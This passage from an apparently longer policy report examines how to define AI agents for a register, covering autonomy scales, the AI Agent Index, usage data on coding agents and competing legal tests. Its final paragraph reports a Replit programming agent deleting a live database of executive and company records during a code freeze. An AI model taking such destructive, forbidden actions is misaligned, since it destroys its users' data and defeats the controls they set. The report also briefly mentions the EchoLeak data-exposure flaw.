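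The AI Agent Index uses both scales in its entry test. Staufer and colleagues require at least "intermediate autonomy", quoting the description of A.3, and say that this corresponds to L2. But A.3's description is closer to L3. An A.3 system does most tasks itself and needs input on critical decisions, while an L3 agent plans and executes most of the work and consults its user. At L2, the user shares the planning and can take over at any point, which is close to the condition in A.2.

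Feng co-wrote both the scale and the Index, so the team may have had unstated reasons for the match, but someone applying the two halves of the rule separately could reach different answers. Feng and colleagues placed OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user, at L2, so it would pass a test set at L2 and probably fail one set at A.3. The effect on the Index is likely to be small, because most of the products in it reach L3 in at least one mode.

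### What the AI Agent Index found

Staufer and colleagues rated 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. Most spanned several levels, and the usual range varied by product type.

Chat assistants generally worked at L1 to L3. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carried out one set of actions and then waited for the user's next message. A single product could span a wider range, with ordinary chat at L1 and "deep research" modes at L3 to L5. ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites from inside the chat, ranged from L2 to L4 and asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout.

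Browser agents worked at L4 to L5. Two of the five, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no real way to steer a task once it had started. A few agents stopped at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and some had a "watch mode" that let users follow critical actions live.

The remaining 13 products were platforms on which companies build agents for their own business, and their level of autonomy depended on the stage. While designing an agent, a person set its triggers, permitted actions and limits by hand, sometimes with help from an AI system working at L1 to L2. The finished agent often ran at L3 to L5, starting whenever an email arrived or a database changed, with nobody involved.

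HubSpot's Breeze, for example, was at L1 to L3 during design and at L5 once automatic triggers started it. It was also one of four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a run. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the only control an L5 agent must have is an off switch. Either HubSpot had not publicly described Breeze's off switch, or Breeze lacked one.

Staufer and colleagues based the Index's ratings on public documentation, websites and papers, and tried demonstrations where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved. They rated the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. The ratings are therefore evidence of what products permit at the upper end, but don't show how often people use them that way.

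### Measurements of autonomy in use

Developers have better evidence of how people use agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The study measures the length of each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth and did not jump with each new model, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes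 the same work sooner without being less autonomous.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Someone who works this way fits none of the upper levels well, because L4 requires the user to give approvals and L5 rules out redirecting the agent while it works.

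Independent data support some of this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

The two sources disagree about whether the agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code did, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked less often than users interrupted, in only about 3% of turns. Their volunteers may differ from Anthropic's wider user base, and both teams relied on language models to classify much of their data, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Baumann and colleagues also found that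 users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, a kind of control that neither approvals nor run length measures.

Anthropic could examine only single tool calls from agents that its customers build, because it could not reliably link the calls into sessions. In a sample of nearly a million calls, a model classified 73% as having some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures are upper limits, since checks showed that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

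Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how users and the agent divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, with about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about sixteen when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. The study excluded runs with no user present, which are presumably among the most autonomous and which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

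GitHub Copilot has a similar pattern of few instructions and many actions. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of its traffic from June 2026, with 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to language models. Users gave instructions only occasionally, and each session averaged about 58 calls.

Some striking figures about agent use don't measure autonomy. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest users on its own staff, at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of work a day with Codex, the company's agent for programming and office tasks. To fit that into 24 hours, each of them must have had at least two and a half agents running at once on average, and the total could have come from many short runs. The company also estimates that 25.6% of individual users had asked Codex at least once for something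 that would take a person more than eight hours. This estimate reflects the size of the task and doesn't measure how closely anyone supervised it.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind those figures, is more cautious about what counts as agentic. It reports that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool, but calls tool use an imperfect proxy because some tool calls are part of a simple conversation and some agents need few tools.

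Most of the detailed evidence on run length and interruptions comes from programming, where users can often test the result by running the code. People may supervise agents differently in law or medicine, where checking the work takes more expertise.

### Does autonomy belong to the product?

The Claude Code figures support an objection to assigning any product an autonomy level. Two people can use the same version of the agent, one approving every action and the other approving none, and the only difference is a setting. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", which depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user oversees it. HubSpot's customers can also choose, because approval is on by default but they can set up agents that run in the background without it.

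In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego object to levels altogether. They see autonomy as a structural change, from a model that produces one answer to a model that runs in a loop. In their view, a small, old model is highly agentic if it runs in such a loop with write access to a database, while the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text. This criterion distinguishes the Lisbon booking agent from the assistant, but it doesn't show whether a person approves each payment, which an inspector would want to know.

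One reply to the first objection is to record the highest level of autonomy a product permits. Feng and colleagues propose a similar scheme of "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it operates at a given level and no higher. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate stating its maximum level with a particular model, set of tools and environment. Recording the maximum gives the register one stable entry per product and warns readers what the product could do.

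The entry would be less informative, though, because any product with a setting that turns off approvals would receive a high level, even if most customers never used the setting. Even experienced Claude Code users ran only a little over 40% of their sessions without approvals. A developer that leaves approvals on by default would get the same entry as one that leaves them off, and so have less reason to choose the safer default. For open-source agents, the maximum may mean very little, because anyone with the skill can remove the approval step from the code.

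Feng and colleagues would also require a new certificate when an agent's tools or environment change, for instance if it gains a tool that can alter a database. Minor updates could go through a faster review, but this could still be a lot of work for products that change every few weeks.

To establish an agent's maximum level, Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks first alone and then with increasing help from a user. The agent's level is the highest one at which it reaches a required success rate with the help that level allows. For example, if the required rate is 80% and an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it can consult its user, its level is L3.

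But a customer could still run the agent alone and accept that it fails 40% of the time. The test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends partly on its competence, although Feng and colleagues want to keep autonomy and capability separate. An unreliable agent with no controls could score lower for autonomy than a reliable one with the same design, which is the wrong order for a register meant to prevent damage.

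Even an accurate maximum is only a rough guide to risk. Feng and colleagues consider an L5 agent that can earn money by itself similar in risk to an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. If the user approves everything without reading it, the two agents are almost the same in practice.

A register could reduce these drawbacks by recording a product's default level of autonomy as well as its maximum, and the settings used in each deployment. Only the organisation or person using the agent can supply those settings, which may soon change. In ChatGPT, the level can change whenever a user switches from ordinary chat to deep research.

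## Action, planning and generality: what separates an agent from an assistant

A program that backs up a company's files every night may run for years without anyone's approval, but few people would call it an AI agent. Most definitions therefore require more than autonomy. A system may also have to act on something outside itself, plan its own steps, or handle many kinds of task. Each requirement excludes different systems from a register.

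### Action: calling a tool or changing something

Some definitions count any tool call as an action. The European Commission gives a function call as its example of what an agent does, and Willison defines an agent by its use of tools in a loop. At an Anthropic conference, Willison (2025) heard the company's Hannah Moran define agents in similar words, as "models using tools in a loop". Other definitions count something as an action only if it changes another system's state, meaning the facts that system holds at a given moment, such as the bookings in an airline's database or a bank account's balance.

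A chatbot that searches the web is an agent under the first kind of definition but not the second. It makes tool calls, often several in a row as it refines its query, without changing the pages it reads.

The US standards institute NIST chose the narrower meaning in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covers agents whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excludes chatbots, and systems that look up documents to answer questions, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. One reply, *Agent Security RFI*, states in a footnote that a chatbot that searches online or runs code "potentially crosses the boundary" between chatbots and agents. Running code is the harder of these to classify. A chatbot that does a calculation in a temporary workspace changes nothing outside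 it, because the files it creates disappear afterwards, but the same code can make lasting changes if it can reach the company's customer database.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes how a large bank's innovation laboratory compared ten platforms for building agents. The bank defines agentic AI as systems that achieve goals for a user or another system, and a single agent can qualify. The system must formulate a sequence of actions and execute it autonomously, and those actions must invoke other systems and "change their state". According to Ali and colleagues, the requirement to change other systems' state separates agentic AI from conversational assistants. Making such changes also makes agentic AI riskier, because errors spread into records and later decisions.

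They restate the definition in the standard mathematics of sequential decisions. At each step t, an agent follows two rules:

a_t = π(o_t, m_t; θ)

m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, o_t, a_t)

The symbols mean the following:

- o_t is the observation, or what the agent receives at step t, such as a user's message or a page of search results;
- m_t is the agent's memory at that step;
- θ is the underlying model;
- π is the policy, which turns the observation and the memory into an action;
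- a_t is the action, which may be a tool call, a message to a person or another agent, or a piece of text;
- μ is the rule for updating the memory, including what stays in the model's context and what goes into outside storage.

The first rule gives the next action and the second gives the memory for the step after it. Both fit an assistant as well as an agent, since a written answer counts as an action. The bank's second clause needs a further expression:

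s_{t+1} ~ T(· | s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the environment, much of which the agent can't observe. T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's tool call, and ~ means "drawn from".

Suppose a user wants to decline a meeting, and one product drafts the email while another sends it. In both, a_1 is a tool call that fetches the invitation. The text of the invitation becomes o_2, and the memory m_2 holds the user's request. In the drafting product, a_2 is text on the user's screen, and no other system changes unless the user copies and sends it. In the sending product, a_2 is a tool call containing the recipient's address and the same text. In the most probable next state, the recipient's inbox has a new message, but there is a small chance that the address is wrong and the message bounces. The two products can use the same model and write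 the same email, but they have different tools.

A product that saves the reply in the drafts folder is harder to classify. It has literally changed another system's state, because the mail server now holds a new record, even though the user can delete the draft and nobody else has seen it. The mathematics doesn't help much, because it gives every tool call a next state, even a search that changes nothing. Ali and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which evaluators tag each tool before testing a platform. The tags record the tool's permissions, whether it changes state, whether anyone can reverse the change, and how severe the side effects could be. Saving a draft would then count as a minor, reversible change, and sending an email as one that is hard to reverse.

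Staufer and colleagues also use the narrower meaning of action in their AI Agent Index. They require write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools, and they distinguish browser agents from chat products with web search, which mainly retrieve and summarise. But systems can also cause harm by reading data. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed private data, and such a leak can happen without changing any records. A register that tested only for write access would leave out a product that can read all of a company's emails and pass their contents to an outsider.

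### Planning: who chooses the steps

Planning means working out which steps will reach a goal, and revising them when something goes wrong. For example, if the Monday evening flight is full, the Lisbon booking agent can try an earlier flight or another airport, even though nobody listed those alternatives.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, treats planning as a matter of software design. In a workflow, language models and tools follow "predefined code paths". In an agent, the model directs its own process and decides how to use its tools. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so it counts a workflow as agentic even though it doesn't call it an agent.

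In a post also titled *Building effective agents*, Willison praised Schluntz and Zhang for giving a clear definition and using it throughout, but not all of their examples fit it well. The simpler of their five workflow patterns follow fixed paths. In prompt chaining, for example, a model writes marketing copy and a second call translates it. In routing, a model sorts customers' questions and the software sends each type to its own process. But in orchestrator-workers, a central model divides a task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand and delegates them to other models. Schluntz and Zhang class this as a workflow, even though a model chooses much of what happens.

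Anthropic's later publications still describe an agent as directing its own process, but they often contrast agents with assistants or chatbots. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) compares agents with assistants that respond to specific questions or prompts. A longer guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, retains the earlier contrast with predefined code paths. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to do what users want "rather than following a fixed script", and explains how this differs from a chatbot. It drops the earlier treatment of workflows as a second kind of agentic system.

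The 2026 article gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, finds the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. When the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent might detect that it doesn't have the figure for that limit. It could then ask the user whether to look up the expense policy, and revise its plan based on what it finds.

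By contrast, a fixed invoice process might use a model for only one step. When an invoice arrives by email, a program saves the attachment. A language model reads it and extracts the supplier, amount and order number. The program checks these against the company's purchase orders. If they match and the amount is below 1,000 euros, the program schedules the payment. Otherwise, it forwards the invoice to a clerk.

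This process sends money out of the company's account with nobody watching, so it changes the state of other systems. But it doesn't plan, because a person wrote every step and the model only fills in three fields. It is a workflow in Anthropic's terms, and it satisfies the second clause of the bank's definition but not the first. It can still do damage, because a forged invoice that quotes a real order number and the right amount could pass the check, and the process won't catch odd bank details unless someone wrote a step to check them.

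Such processes are probably common. Ali and colleagues report that most of the enterprise deployments they observed were workflows with agentic steps, though their experience was at one bank. They advise companies to use the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the result, and Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works. A register that left out workflows could therefore miss most of the AI systems that change records in a well-run company.

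The AI Agent Index includes some of these systems indirectly. Staufer and colleagues describe its 13 business platforms as typically workflow builders with agentic actions at particular steps, and they list all 13 as agents. A customer could use one of these platforms to build exactly the invoice process above, which would fail Anthropic's test even though the platform is listed as an agent.

A small change can also bring the invoice process closer to an agent, such as letting the model search old emails, write to the supplier or reject the invoice when the order number doesn't match. A person still fixed most of the process, but the model now chooses what happens at one important point. Ali and colleagues place systems on a continuum according to how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task remains open until the system runs. Robotic process automation, in which software follows fixed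 rules to imitate a person clicking through other programs, is at one end.

Recording where a system falls on that continuum helps in judging its risks. In a workflow, the programmer can put a check between any two steps, but an agent's steps vary from one run to the next. Anthropic also warns that an agent's errors can compound. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step task only about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this is only a rough illustration. An inspector can use a system's planning to judge how it might fail, and its write access to judge how much harm the failure could do.

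### Generality: how many kinds of task

Generality is the range of tasks that a system can handle. ChatGPT's agent mode is clearly general. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives examples that include briefing a user on upcoming client meetings, buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast, and making slides about three competitors. A program that can only trade shares clearly has little generality, even if it places thousands of orders a day without approval and adjusts as prices move.

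Staufer and colleagues require an agent to adapt to new tasks and to be capable of general-purpose work in practice, however it is marketed. This excludes agents that only write code or analyse legal documents. They left out GitHub Copilot for this reason but included Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to programmers, because it can do many other jobs by writing and running code. The Lisbon booking agent would fail this test if it could book only flights and hotels.

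Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from generality, and they count Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, among earlier agentic systems. But breadth still affects their ratings. They place a program that plays every board game expertly above one that plays only chess, because it copes with more complex environments, and their measure of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve.

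The table below applies the three requirements to six systems, using state change as the test of action.

| System | Changes something outside itself | Chooses its own steps | Handles many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | no | partly | yes |
| Invoice process with one model step | yes | no | no |
| Lisbon booking agent | yes | yes | no |
| Share-trading program | yes | depends on the design | no |
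| Driverless car | yes | yes | no |
| ChatGPT's agent mode | yes | yes | yes |

Five of the six systems change something outside themselves, but only ChatGPT's agent mode meets all three requirements. The generality requirement alone excludes the booking agent, the driverless car and any bot with a single job, such as resetting passwords.

One argument for leaving narrow systems out of the register is that they are easier to oversee by other means. A tester can examine a driverless car on the task of driving, whereas nobody can list everything that a general agent might be asked to do. Financial and road-safety authorities also have their own rules for trading programs and cars, so a second register could duplicate their work. A register team would also learn much less about each system if it had to cover every password bot. Staufer and colleagues, who collected 45 fields of information about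 each product, excluded domain-specific agents to concentrate on those with the broadest impact.

On the other hand, the harm a system can do doesn't depend on how many kinds of task it can perform. A trading program could lose more money in a minute than the booking agent could spend in a year. Many narrow systems also have no specialist regulator. A bot that only closes customer accounts, for example, could cut thousands of people off from a service by mistake. A generality requirement would also be easy to avoid, since a company could split one general agent into a dozen single-purpose agents that together do the same work.

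A research catalogue can reasonably exclude narrow systems, because its compilers have to limit their work somehow. The case for excluding them is much weaker for a government register meant to prevent harm or find the people responsible for it. Such a register could list narrow systems that change important records. If an authority already oversees a car or a trading program, the register could simply refer to that authority.

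### Whether behaviour can show that a system has a goal

Action, planning and generality are easier to define if we can say that a system is pursuing a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to judge this from how the system behaves.

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer treats a thing as if it had beliefs and aims, and sees whether this helps to predict what it will do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the view as saying that an agent is something whose behaviour one can usefully understand as trying to optimise an objective. For example, people predict a chess program's moves more easily by assuming that it is trying to win than by reading its code. The stance doesn't require any claim about the program's inner workings. But it also works for a thermostat, which one can describe as trying to keep a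 room at 20 degrees, and observers may disagree about when such a description is useful.

Kenton and colleagues also warn that one mathematical version of the intentional stance, which considers only what a system actually does, could mistake a rock for an agent. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly.

One definition describes an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

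They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise the cheese is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

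pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. The experimenter then makes the cheese more likely to be on the left, so that q = 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The chance is now 0.30 if it chooses right and 0.70 if it chooses left, so a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25.

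A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the change, it cared about its position only as a way of reaching the cheese.

For machines, the result depends on what one counts as part of the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they conclude that a program that learns by trial and error generally fails the test once training ends and its policy is frozen, but the training process as a whole passes.

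Language-model agents fit this scheme less well, because a model with frozen parameters can still respond to new information in its context. Suppose a tester swaps the functions of the "Reserve" and "Cancel" buttons on an airline's website and tells the Lisbon booking agent about it. The agent may well press the other button, which looks like the adaptation the test requires. But an assistant that only gives advice may also adapt, by telling its user to press the other button. The test can therefore provide evidence of goal-directedness without separating agents from assistants.

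The method would also be difficult to use for a register. The proof that it identifies agents correctly assumes that the agents always make the best possible choice, and that the experimenter can alter each relevant part of the environment and make the agents aware of the change. Commercial agents make mistakes, and the people compiling a register can rarely run such experiments on someone else's product.

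Registers use observable proxies instead. Staufer and colleagues looked for signs such as write access, a choice of tools, and several consecutive tool calls without step-by-step instructions. They note that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and don't imply that software has human-like intentions. Shavit and colleagues similarly avoid the question by assuming that one can model an agentic system as having goals, even if its only goal is to follow instructions.

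These proxies are crude, but asking experts to judge planning ability directly may not work any better. In the bank's trial, panels watched vendors' demonstrations and scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine qualities, including planning, memory and ease of use. Planning scores correlated with total scores at 0.99. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of ratings move together, was 0.98 across the nine qualities, out of a maximum of 1. Platforms with such different histories should have had more varied strengths. Ali and colleagues concluded that the panels' overall impressions had influenced nearly all the scores. They recommend measuring agents from records of repeated runs on the buyer's own computers, which is more reliable but requires access that few outsiders have.

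### ChatGPT's change from chatbot to agent

Even a correct classification may soon be out of date. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues contrasted the popular idea of an agent with GPT-4, which could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, cite that paper when they write that ChatGPT alone "would not be considered agentic". Their statement is more definite than the view of Shavit and colleagues, who saw no clear line between agents and GPT-4.

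It was also out of date as a description of the product. Flehmig and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, four months after OpenAI added an agent mode to ChatGPT. They may have meant ChatGPT without any tools, but by then paying customers could switch to agent mode in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI described the release as the first time that users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web. The agent had its own virtual computer, with a browser and a terminal for running commands. It could make purchases and send emails, so OpenAI trained it to ask for permission before buying anything and required users to supervise it while it sent emails. OpenAI also trained it to refuse bank transfers.

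OpenAI has since marked its launch announcement as outdated. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026) reports that the company began to release ChatGPT Work, an agent for tasks more complex than a typical chat request, in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities. A 2023 register entry that described ChatGPT as a chatbot would have needed several revisions by then, and only a date on the entry would show which version of ChatGPT it described.

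The most recent addition also shows why product names are a poor guide. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* extended a feature called dots to more subscribers and described them as "proactive personal assistants". In one example, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The user didn't ask for any of this or choose the steps, and the request creates a record in the shop's systems. Dots can also look for apartments and help rearrange volunteers' shifts. They meet all three requirements for an agent, but a register that relied on OpenAI's description would list them as assistants.

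## Turning the criteria into a yes-or-no test

Autonomy, action, planning and generality come in degrees, but a register either lists a system or leaves it out. Whoever compiles one therefore has to choose a cut-off for each property and decide whether a system must meet all of the cut-offs or only some.

### The AI Agent Index's rule

Staufer and colleagues did this for the AI Agent Index without proposing a definition of their own. They took four properties from earlier research and set a threshold for each. To qualify, a system had to have all of the following on 31 December 2025:

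- autonomy of at least L2, where the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together;
- the ability to make at least three tool calls reliably by itself, starting from a general request without step-by-step instructions;
- write access to a computer and a choice of which tools to use;
- generality, or the ability to cope with vague instructions and new tasks instead of performing one narrow function.

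The three tool calls stand in for planning, which is hard to observe directly. The Lisbon booking agent would make three calls if it searched for flights, searched for hotels and then paid. But the count depends on how the programmer divides the work into tools. If a single tool called "book trip" handled both searches and the payment, the same booking would take one call.

Because a system must pass every threshold, each threshold can only remove systems from the list. A rule that required any three of the four properties could admit some systems that fail on generality. Requiring all four is simpler to apply, because an annotator can stop at the first failure and nobody has to decide how much autonomy makes up for a lack of generality.

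The Index also had criteria for impact and practicality. A system met the impact criteria if it had at least 10,000 searches (or, if open source, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups, or had signed certain safety commitments. To meet the practicality criteria, a product had to be open to the public, usable without software engineering skills, and capable of general-purpose work. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, found with the help of language models, and ended with 30 products. An agent from a small company, or one that a bank uses only internally, could pass all four agency thresholds and still be left out of the Index.

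### A looser test

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, used a much looser test. (This is the Feng of the L1 to L5 scale.) They were looking for features of user interfaces that regulators could require, such as a button that pauses an agent or a page where users can edit its memory. They counted a system as agentic if it met four conditions:

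- the public can use it, or can read detailed documentation of how it works;
- a user can keep interacting with it through a graphical interface or a command line;
- it plans, reasons and acts over two or more steps;
- it uses external tools to do things that a language model cannot do alone.

Only the last two conditions concern agency. A system doesn't need write access, generality or any particular level of autonomy to qualify. The 22 systems that Feng, Kim and colleagues analysed include GitHub Copilot's agent mode and three "deep research" products, which mainly find and summarise information. Nine of the 22, including a tool for debugging teams of agents, come from academic papers.

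The looser test produced a shorter list than the Index because its users were collecting examples, not trying to find every system that qualified. A list's length is therefore a poor guide to how strict its criteria are. The looser test's conditions also suit its purpose, since a study of interfaces can include a product that can only read, but not software that runs in the background with no interface.

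### Seven systems and four tests

To see how much the choice of test matters, consider seven invented products, all on public sale:

- A search chatbot breaks a question into several web searches, refines them as results come in, and writes an answer.
- A code suggester proposes the next few lines while a programmer types.
- A coding agent receives a description of a fault, edits the program, runs tests and tries again until they pass. It can run any command on the computer.
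- A browser agent fills in forms and buys things on websites, and asks its user before paying.
- A refund bot chats with a shop's customers. It decides which records to look up and can refund up to 50 euros, but it has no other job.
- An invoice process follows fixed steps and uses a language model only to read the supplier, amount and order number.
- A trading program receives an instruction to sell a large block of shares by the end of the day. It divides the order into parts and uses a model trained on past prices to time each sale, changing its plan as the market moves.

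The tests include the Index's four agency thresholds, the conditions that Feng, Kim and colleagues used, and the European Commission's broad description of an agent. The Commission's description covers systems that process input from their environment and carry out actions, such as function calls, that may affect it.

The remaining test comes from SB 1106, a California bill whose amended text appears on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 1106* (2026). The bill covers an AI system that can pursue "multistep or abstract goals" by independently dividing them into tasks or delegating them. The system must also adjust its behaviour to results without waiting for the user, and be able to act in the world, for example by running code, using external tools or making purchases. The bill excludes a system that only responds to direct prompts and "lacks network egress or shell access", meaning it cannot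 send data out to a network or run commands on a computer.

| System | AI Agent Index | Interface study | California bill | Commission's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search chatbot | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Code suggester | no | no | no | no |
| Coding agent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Browser agent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Refund bot | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Invoice process | no | no | no | yes |
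| Trading program | no | no | yes | yes |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The number of systems that qualify triples from the strictest test to the broadest. All four tests give the same answer only for the code suggester, the coding agent and the browser agent. Three of the four disputed systems move money (the refund bot, the invoice process and the trading program), and the Index's thresholds exclude all three.

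Some of these verdicts are debatable. The code suggester would pass the Commission's test if showing text on a screen counted as affecting the environment. Whether the search chatbot is agentic under the California bill depends on how the "or" in the exclusion is read, because the chatbot can send queries to the web but can't run commands. It counts as agentic if the exclusion applies only to systems that lack both abilities, which seems the natural reading, but not if lacking either one is enough.

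Small changes in wording have similar effects. The June version of the bill covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output involves chance. It might not have covered a trading program that always places the same order in response to the same prices, but the July version would. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that the June wording was too narrow. But its proposed replacement requires "multiple coordinated AI agents", so none of the seven products would qualify if each is a single system.

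### Wrong entries and the incentives behind them

People also make mistakes when they apply a test, and even low error rates can badly distort a register. Suppose a government department has 200 AI systems, 20 of which meet its test for an agent. Officials miss 10% of the agents and wrongly list 5% of the other 180 systems. The register then contains 18 agents and 9 systems that are not agents, so a third of its entries are wrong even though the officials judged at least 90% of each group correctly.

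Mistaken entries are easier to correct than omissions. An inspector who opens one loses some time but can fix it, while a missing agent has no entry for anyone to check. This is a reason to list doubtful cases in a register meant to prevent harm.

Companies' descriptions of their own products add to both kinds of error. Osmond and Jego discuss an exaggeration from October 2025, when the Bank of Singapore announced an agentic tool that writes reports on the sources of clients' wealth. The bank described agentic AI as a "fundamental shift from passive assistance to proactive autonomy" and said that such systems could start tasks independently. Osmond and Jego reply that the tool does nothing until a relationship manager uploads documents. They add that the "learning" the bank advertised is only retrieving stored text, since the underlying model doesn't change.

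The announcement does seem inflated, but it's less clear that the tool was mislabelled. The coding agent above also waits for someone to start it, and it passes every test in the table. It matters more whether the bank's tool chooses its own steps once the documents arrive, and a press release is weak evidence about that.

Conversely, suppliers will probably be more tempted to call an agent an assistant as agents attract legal duties. In China, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, agents in sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. A hospital supplier could therefore avoid a lot of work if officials accepted that its product was only an assistant.

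There is only indirect evidence that companies already do this to avoid duties. OpenAI calls its dots "personal assistants" although they can start a refund request that nobody asked for. But the company markets other products as agents, so it may have chosen the term because it sounds friendly. Regulators do expect some evasion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) warn providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to get around the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. That warning is about how a product is designed, though, since renaming it would not remove the duty.

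Staufer and colleagues judged products by what they could do, "regardless of how they are advertised". This rule is sensible whether a label overstates or understates a product's abilities. Marketing still has some influence, because they relied on public information, much of which comes from the developers themselves.

### Whether high thresholds exempt risky systems

Osmond and Jego argue that a definition can leave out dangerous systems even if everyone labels their products honestly. They write that regulators who define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5 systems" create "a *de facto* safe harbour" for Level 3 agents. A safe harbour protects people from legal liability as long as they stay within certain limits. Osmond and Jego's Level 3 is a single model that plans and carries out several steps with tools, but without persistence. This differs from L3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which describes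 the user's role.

They are right that such systems already carry serious risks. *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis of the California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts a case that *Fortune* reported in July 2025. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a programming agent from Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. An agent can do this kind of damage without coordinating with other agents or running for weeks.

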